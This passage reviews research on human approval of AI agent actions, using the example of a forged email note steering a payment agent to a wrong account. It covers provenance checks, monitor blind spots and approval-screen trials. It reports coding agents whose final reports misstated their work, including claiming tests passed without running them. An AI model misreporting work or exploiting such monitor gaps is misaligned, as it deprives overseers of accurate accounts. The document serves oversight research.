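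The argument is strongest for tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If the agent has to reconcile 30 invoices, it must do some of the work in the text, as it did in the file-locking task. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that a monitor can rely on a model's reasoning just because the model needs it. The paper separates questions about why a model acted from those about the steps it took. An agent could write out all its arithmetic for the 30 invoices without mentioning why it trusted one of them.

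Explanations can also be useful without being complete. One way to measure their usefulness is to compare how well someone predicts the model's behavior in a related case with and without its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a second model as the predictor and found that explanations improved predictions for every model tested. It also found evidence that a model's own explanations contain information that an outside observer could not supply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-written rationales with attribution scores turned into sentences, and found that the benefit of each depended on the model and the format. But an average improvement is weak evidence that an explanation would reveal a forged document, because one that predicts ordinary payments well may still omit the unusual input behind this payment.

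Seeing an agent's reasoning may help little in detecting influences that arrive through tools. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect whether answers had followed a preference, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the reasoning included, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. Including the reasoning raised the score by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message, but made no clearly measurable difference for cues in tool results. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the reasoning in all cases.

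Developers may be able to improve on this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that encourages reasoning to keep as much information as possible about the model's output. The method restored much of the monitorability that some models had lost, and made the safety behavior of other models easier to predict on three benchmarks. But it targets information about the output rather than the inputs, so an approver would still need to know whether it makes an agent more likely to mention the bank note.

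Stated reasons are most useful to an approver as leads on what to test. If the Arden agent's reasoning contains "the email gives new bank details", a developer or an automatic check can test the note first. Forty reruns from step 2 without the note take 120 model calls, compared with 400 for resampling every step of this short run. The saving grows quickly with longer runs. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the check should still test it, because the account number in the proposed payment matches the one in the note.

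## Checking whether the traced inputs justify the action

Reruns can show that the note made the agent choose account C, but a genuine note would have had the same effect. A sound record can also justify a payment that it did not influence. Checking whether the inputs justify an action therefore requires comparing their content with the action, and software can do part of this before the approval prompt appears.

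### Checking the tool, the arguments and the reading of the request

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which examines a proposed tool call before it runs. It looks for calls that depart from the user's intent because the agent misunderstood the request or made an unjustified assumption. It skips tools that only read data. For other tools, it makes three checks in order and blocks the call as soon as one fails. A subtask here is a piece of work that one tool call can do.

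| Check | What must hold | In the Arden run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The documentation describes the tool (SpecifiedBy), the subtask advances the user's request (ContributeTo), and the tool suits the subtask (RelevantTo) | The payment tool suits the subtask of paying the invoice |
| Arguments | Each value follows from the request or an earlier tool result (DerivedFrom), and the call with these values does the subtask (CanAddress) | 4,180 follows from the invoice total and C from the note |
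| Interpretation | No different call would also pass the tool and argument checks | A payment to account B might also pass |

DerivedFrom doesn't require an exact copy. If a user mentions owing two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes. The argument check skips text the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email.

Account C would probably satisfy DerivedFrom, because any earlier tool result counts as evidence, regardless of who wrote its text. CanAddress depends on the subtask, which ProvenanceGuard takes from the agent's own plan. Account C should fail if the subtask is "pay Arden at the account on file", but it passes if the plan already includes "pay Arden's new account, C". The payment might still be caught by the interpretation check, in which a model looks for calls that the context would justify, without seeing the proposed one. If the model finds payments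 to both B and C, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call and can ask the user. It would then also block a correct payment to account B. But the formal definition ties this check to the same subtask, so the model could miss the payment to B if the plan names account C.

A language model judges most of these relations, so the links are inferred. They concern support rather than cause, since ProvenanceGuard never removes an input and reruns the agent to see what changes. A DerivedFrom link from the note to account C means only that the note could have supplied the number.

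She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. They compared it with asking a model whether the call was misaligned, and with a single prompt that describes all three checks. The table shows averages across the models.

| Measure | Asking directly | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
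| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |

She and colleagues measured the fall to 2.1% on requests with missing information, which they selected from Agent-SafetyBench. The interpretation check is designed to catch such requests. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, and results there depended heavily on the model. With ProvenanceGuard, Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.3% of misaligned runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51%. GPT-5 missed more with ProvenanceGuard (7.4%) than when asked directly (2.3%). The rise in interruptions of aligned runs was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

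The tests also leave out attacks and cover only agents that make honest mistakes, so these figures don't show how often ProvenanceGuard would stop a payment based on a forged note. ProvenanceGuard takes 2.9 seconds per case with one of the quicker commercial models, which is fast enough to run before an approval prompt.

### Which sources may authorize which arguments

ProvenanceGuard would be more useful for Arden if it gave an outsider's email less authority than the user's request. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, state a rule that does this. They divide an agent's inputs into two sets. Trusted inputs, K, come from the user and the deployment, meaning the request, the policies and the tool descriptions. External inputs, G, are whatever the agent reads while it works, including emails, web pages and tool results. An action is admissible when

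- K authorizes the operation and its target, and
- K or G supports the arguments.

Text the agent writes after reading external material also counts as external, so copying account C into a plan doesn't give it the user's authority.

| Part of the payment | Source | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: make a payment | User's request | Authorized |
| Payee: Arden | User's request | Authorized |
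| Account: C | Note in the email | Refused, because only external material names it |
| Account: B, if the agent had proposed it | Supplier record, which the request refers to | Authorized if the request covers whatever account the record lists |
| Amount: 4,180 dollars | Invoice total | Allowed, because external material may supply it |

Account B needs the condition because the user never typed its number. In a similar example from Yan and colleagues, the user names account B outright, and the invoice asks for payment to account C. The Arden user wrote "the account on file", and the agent reads the file through a tool, which makes the supplier record external. The user's phrase most naturally authorizes whichever account the record lists. To build that reading into the system, someone has to specify which table is "the file" and exclude entries that the agent wrote after reading outside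 material. Otherwise, the agent could copy account C into the table and then pay it.

The rule also lets an outsider set the amount, so a forged invoice with an inflated total would pass. To guard against this, a company could require the total to match a purchase order.

PROVISO is a small trained network that compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as a refusal or another way to finish the task, and picks the one it predicts will turn out better. It does not apply the rule step by step. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark on examples with known outcomes. In a simulated payment task, a quarter of the cases contained a conflict between the user's authorization and the files the agent read. PROVISO achieved 88.5% utility, with unsafe transfers in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

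It is less clear whether the network has learned the rule. It reads the inputs twice, and when Yan and colleagues disabled the second reading, utility on the payment task fell to 78.5%. The loss was 13 percentage points larger where trusted and external inputs conflicted, which suggests that the network compares them. But in a test on detecting malicious add-ons for agents, removing the tags that mark each input's role barely changed the network's accuracy.

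Applying the rule explicitly would be better for an approval screen. Software could then show the approver that account C appears only in an outside email, whereas PROVISO outputs a score. Yan and colleagues also recommend keeping human confirmation for irreversible actions.

### How often citations support their claims

An approval screen could also show cited claims to justify an action, such as "C is Arden's current account" with a link to the invoice email. There is little data on citations in approval requests, but several recent studies have checked citations in AI-written reports and search summaries.

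*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that researched questions on the web and wrote reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer research, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have replaced both, but a working link to a relevant page is still weak evidence for the claim it accompanies.

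Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, found very different levels of support for the summaries' claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split summaries for popular searches into 98,020 small claims and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used detailed health questions and estimated that 56.7% of cited statements were supported. Separately, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

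Whether an approver sees a warning such as "this source does not support the claim" depends partly on which checker the developer chose. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the claims that people considered supported, so much of the higher figure is probably false alarms. In pairwise comparisons of three checkers, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged.

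Checkers also need the whole source. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only the opening of a passage can multiply the apparent failure rate, because the supporting sentence may come later. When an action needs approval, the developer should give the checker the full email and supplier record, which the harness already has if it saved the complete tool results.

Some cited pages don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. For documents the agent read during the run, an approval system can rule out fabricated citations by accepting only citations that match an item in the log.

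### Real numbers from the wrong place

A number can appear in the agent's files and still be the wrong one for the proposed action. Suppose the agent proposes to pay Arden at account D, but the supplier table lists D in the row for Bexley. A search of the table would find D, even though it is the wrong account for this payment.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that this kind of error was common in papers written by AI research agents. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, using the files the agents had produced. Of the 211 that were results, 53 lacked support. Of those 53, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files. When the sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, values from the wrong source make up 81% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a standard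 deviation as an average error. In another case, a figure of 1.57 matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

Checking that a value appears somewhere in the files is nearly useless against such errors. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around it in the file:

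score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the file's labels and path. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom lowers the score for long, generic labels that share words with many passages. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38, above the threshold of 0.12. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, below the threshold.

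To guard against chance matches, the checker also repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. People could trace 78 of the 85 certified numbers to the right source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and in the final test people could trace 19 of the 31 it had left uncertified. "Not verified" should therefore prompt a closer look and not count as evidence of an error.

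Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labelers, recognized nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 numbers from the wrong source. When it and the checker both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. The two methods work well together because the model rarely misses a good source and the checker is less likely to accept a bad one.

Payments should be easier to check than research papers. Every row of the supplier table has a name, so software can require the account number to come from Arden's row without scoring the surrounding words.

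### What a support check can miss

A support check tests only whether a source backs a claim, so even a perfect one would accept a claim that accurately repeats the forged note. Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of the health summaries was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source was largely independent of how faithfully the claims based on it reflected its content. A developer therefore has to check the source itself as well as whether it supports the claim. For Arden, this could mean calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

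Evidence can also be missing. If the agent never opens the supplier record, its context contains only account C, and ProvenanceGuard's interpretation check may find no alternative. The authority rule would still block the payment, because account C doesn't appear in any trusted source. A company could also require a supplier lookup before every payment, so that the approver always has a record to compare with the email.

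Even when the agent has read everything, it may leave out how the sources are related. Two emails giving account C look like independent confirmation unless the approver knows that the same person sent both. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specifies an audit for such omissions in search answers. If the evidence about a relationship is incomplete, the audit records the question as unresolved instead of assuming that the sources are independent. The tests so far check only whether software follows the specification on artificial records, so nobody knows how many real omissions the audit would find.

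A request can also leave the choice open. If the user had written only "pay Arden's March invoice", a support check could find a document supporting either account. She and her colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it or declining it. In such cases, the agent should ask the user what to do before it proposes anything. If it picks account C and asks for approval, the approver may never learn that there was another account.

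## What trials of agent approval screens and traces found

Software can trace account C to the bank note, test whether the note changed the agent's choice, and check whether the note justifies the payment. These checks protect the company only if the approver then refuses to pay. Few studies have tested whether displaying these results changes what people decide. The most relevant is a trial of the Cumulative Consent Ledger, the approval screen that Hossain and colleagues built on their file tracker.

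### The Cumulative Consent Ledger trial

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice cases, each person approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, making 960 decisions in all. Half of the actions were legitimate, and the other half broke a restriction the user had set at the start. The cases covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

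The conventional screen showed a short description of the action. The exact-action screen added the tool's arguments. The log screen also showed the user's original restriction and every recorded event in time order. The Ledger screen had the same facts as the log screen but arranged them around the action's consequence.

In the case of the auditor who may receive only summary totals, the Ledger quotes that restriction at the top and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. A note just above the buttons explains that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The Ledger also highlights the two events behind this note, and the approver can open them. It doesn't flag the action as breaking the restriction, so the approver still has to judge that. The log screen includes the same two events, but the approver has to find them and work out how they are connected.

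| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Time-ordered log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

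The approval rate for unsafe actions was 30.8 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the conventional screen, and the rate for legitimate actions was 5.8 points lower. The second figure matters because an approver could avoid every unsafe approval by refusing everything. People with more information were therefore better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, and a little more inclined to refuse.

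Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log screen's unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points below the conventional screen's, and the Ledger's was another 8.3 points lower. The log and the Ledger held the same facts, so the second difference is the best test of whether organizing the evidence helps. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and between cases estimated that difference at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The Ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect or slight harm.

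The effect on comprehension is also uncertain. After adjustment, comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger than with the log (interval −4.1 to 14.8). Approval of legitimate actions was 1.7 points lower (−10.9 to 7.5). The evidence that the Ledger saved time is somewhat clearer. It saved about 5.4 seconds per decision (0.1 to 11.0), though that interval applies only to this set of cases. Participants found the Ledger about as demanding as the log, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

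The trial also asked people how confident they were and calculated a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the person's stated confidence, o is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. The average score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the Ledger. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated confidence, but the score also improves when people make more correct decisions. If everyone had always stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence, the scores would have been 0.174 and 0.155, a gap almost as large as the real one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the Ledger made people better at knowing when they might be wrong.

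### What the Ledger trial leaves open

The Ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, which is where tracing should matter most. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions with each screen. Across all 12-step workflows, they approved 13 of 60 unsafe actions with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. They also did slightly better with the Ledger when the proposed action alone revealed the violation (7 of 40, compared with 10 of 40), a difference that lineage can't explain. These groups are small, and some overlap.

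Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short for a long chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. For example, if the Arden agent had copied account C into the supplier table before proposing the payment, a sentence naming the table as the source would be true but would probably reassure the approver.

No comparison in the trial isolates the effect of lineage. The log screen added both the user's restriction and the history of events, so the restriction alone might have produced much of the improvement. The monitor behind the Ledger made fewer detections without the restriction than without the lineage links, which gives some reason to suspect this. The Ledger also differed from the log in several ways, including the order of the facts, the links between events and the statement of the consequence.

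The setting was also unusual in that half of the requests were malicious, whereas violations at work may be so rare that people get used to approving requests. The participants were volunteers, not professional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

The trial assumed that the summaries on the Ledger screen were correct, but the monitor misses some violations. The approver would then see a tidy screen that omits the fact they need. Hossain and colleagues propose showing people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to test whether they notice.

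An agent's own summary would be even riskier. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Some claims had no matching action. One agent reported "All tests pass", but according to the log it had only searched the test files and never run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log. The Ledger avoids this problem by relying on the monitor's record of tool calls instead of the agent's account.

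### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft interface for supervising agents that use a web browser. Its trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines the trace and possible replacements in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

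The first test used the standard trace. Participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a list of tuna recipes in 5 of 10 and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in 10 of 12.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace wrongly listed three items as added to the cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant believed the trace. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to check.

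Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave a short justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification design listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People could also see the full trace with each design.

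| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The flowchart most resembles the provenance graphs that software can build from an agent's log, and it had the worst results on wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the Arden run would look reasonable too, with three boxes for opening the invoice, looking up the supplier and proposing the payment. It would not show that the account number came from the wrong document.

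The specification design might have exposed the problem by listing "Account C is Arden's current account" as an assumption. One participant preferred this design because it showed what the agent could not find. But each design used different tasks, so some tasks may have been harder, and the percentages for wrong answers come from only 23 judgments per design. Participants also took longest with the specification. They returned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, partly because they found it hard to relate the requirements to what the agent had done.

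For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the trace, so clicking a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. For example, average confidence after missing an error was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard trace. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation of about 1.34 and correcting for sample size gives a g of 0.85.

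| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the standard trace. The paper's figures imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, two with the standard trace and none with the new one.

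The ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Participants also often checked easily verified parts, such as arithmetic, while missing an error elsewhere. But the test may understate the benefit of the new interface, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves.

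### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the Ledger and Magentic-UI studies, most of the evidence was on the screen, and people had to use it well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites designed to mislead the agent and its supervisor. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to share personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

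Participants supervised recorded runs, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

People avoided ten of the patterns more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, including the four ties.) The supervisors weren't responsible for all of the gain. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are also the patterns that participants avoided least often when supervising.

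| Pattern where Operator asked the user | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

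Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer, so the differences between them are uncertain. Even so, an agent that asks at the right moment can still get a bad answer. Tang and colleagues report that participants nearly always examined and confirmed the agent's actions when it explicitly asked. Some of the participants' good results came from caution, as they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, whether or not they had recognized the trick.

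Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. The interface showed the agent's actions but not its reasons, so thirteen participants had to guess why it had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

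For the Arden payment, the approver might similarly examine account C and never think to look for another account. Showing the agent's reasons might save the approver from guessing, but it could also keep attention on the agent's choice. The study did not compare supervision with and without reasons, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger. Research that Hossain and colleagues cite found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent is deceiving them.

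### Defects that pass the automatic checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a coding agent's code is wrong but passes its tests. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not catch in two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

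Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a company could not rely on approvers to say when they need help.

Clicks and messages are poor evidence that someone has reviewed an agent's work carefully. Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking.

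Skill at the task mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Self-reported experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Similarly, an approver who knows how suppliers change their bank details may be better prepared to judge the Arden payment than one who has approved hundreds of agent actions.

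A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, though the second group had only 11 cases.

Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the study (51%, up from 28% in the first half), after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed, even though many of them had learned from those results that they had missed a defect.

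### Reading a trace and changing the plan

Some trials measure whether people can find information in a trace but don't ask them to approve anything. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their new trace viewer with the standard dashboard for an open-source agent. Both contained the same categories of information, but AgentGUI separated the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and showed how long each activity took.

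Eight people used both viewers to answer questions about an agent's activity, such as what files it had produced. With AgentGUI they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

The study shows that layout affects how quickly people find a fact they are looking for. With a good viewer, the Arden approver could quickly find the note if asked which document contains account C. But nobody asks that question, so the approver must first suspect that the account number might be wrong.

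A person can also influence an agent before it proposes anything risky. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed.

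For Arden, a plan that specifies "use the account in the supplier record" might keep the wrong payment from reaching the approval screen. It would do less to help an approver spot the error if the agent proposed that payment anyway.

### Where the trials agree

The studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank the displays.

| Trial | What changed | Task | Effect on catching problems |
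|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger and log, Hossain and colleagues | Same facts, organized around the consequence | Approve or deny an action | Probably better, but uncertain |
| New Magentic-UI interface, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Judge a finished answer | No more errors found |
| AgentGUI, Zhao and colleagues | Clearer layout of similar information | Look up facts about a run | Not tested |
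| Manipulative websites, Tang and colleagues | Supervising an agent instead of working alone | Avoid a manipulative design | Often better, partly because of the agent |
| Plan-based supervision, Chen and colleagues | How people and agents shared the work | Stop problematic actions | Less improvement in stopping them than in preventing them |

Better organization saved time in all three trials that compared displays with similar underlying information. The evidence that it helps people catch more mistakes is weaker. The Ledger's advantage over the log could be due to chance, and participants missed as many wrong answers with the new Magentic-UI interface as with the old one. Faster reviews help an approver who handles dozens of requests a day, but a developer who measures only speed could choose a screen that speeds up reviews without helping people catch more errors.

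Confidence is a poor guide to whether a review worked. People were often confident when they missed silent defects, and the new Magentic-UI interface made them more confident when they missed an error. Participants using the Ledger had the best Brier score, which seems to contradict this, but most of their advantage over those using the log could come from their higher accuracy. The summaries may also explain part of the contrast, because the Ledger's statements were always correct in the trial, whereas some of the ticks in Magentic-UI repeated the agent's mistakes.

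People also did better when a problem was obvious. They readily dealt with failed tests but often missed defects that the tests didn't catch. On the manipulative websites, many noticed an extra item in the shopping cart but missed information that the page played down. An approval screen that just lists the bank note and the supplier record as two sources might therefore achieve little. A warning such as "The email gives account C, but the supplier record lists account B" would make the conflict much harder to miss. None of these trials tested a warning like that, or showed people influence scores or replay results.

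Participants in these studies also had a reason to look at the evidence, because researchers had asked them to judge, supervise or search. At work, people choose how closely to follow an agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 26.2% of practitioners reported watching which files the agent reads. Most approvers would therefore have missed the agent opening the Arden email, and would depend on the approval screen to learn about it.

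## How sources and explanations affect reliance on AI answers

Only a few trials have tested provenance for agent actions, but many more studies have examined how people judge answers from AI systems. Like an approver, someone who reads an AI's answer has to accept or reject it, and can err by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance).

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors and distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often mix up. An approver who suspects that account C is wrong is skeptical. Comparing the account with another source is verification, which can fail, for instance if the approver opens only the invoice email. Approving the payment is reliance. An approver can be skeptical and still approve because checking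 takes too long, or refuse without having found anything wrong.

All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When one of these studies finds that people accepted fewer wrong answers, it often can't show whether they checked the answers more or just became more cautious.

### Citations and trust

A citation can make people trust an answer more even if they never look at the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions.

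Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Relevance mattered more than the number of citations. After adjustment for demographic differences, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. The paper concludes that even random citations increase trust, but these figures imply a gain of only about 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

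Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Checking only meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Answers that people checked had lower trust ratings. Distrust may have led people to check, or seeing the address may have lowered their trust. The experiment didn't record which answers were right, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was warranted.

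### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, controlled which answers were wrong. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants didn't know this. Its responses included an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, not an account of how the model produced it.

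| Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction.

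Average accuracy was highest with sources alone, but that ranking depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the same rates of agreement, people would have been more accurate with both sources and explanations if Theta had been right more than about 57% of the time. That calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. For Arden, refusing a correct payment causes a delay, while approving a forged one could cost 4,180 dollars. Designers of an approval screen should therefore give more weight to the wrong answers people accept than to the right ones they reject.

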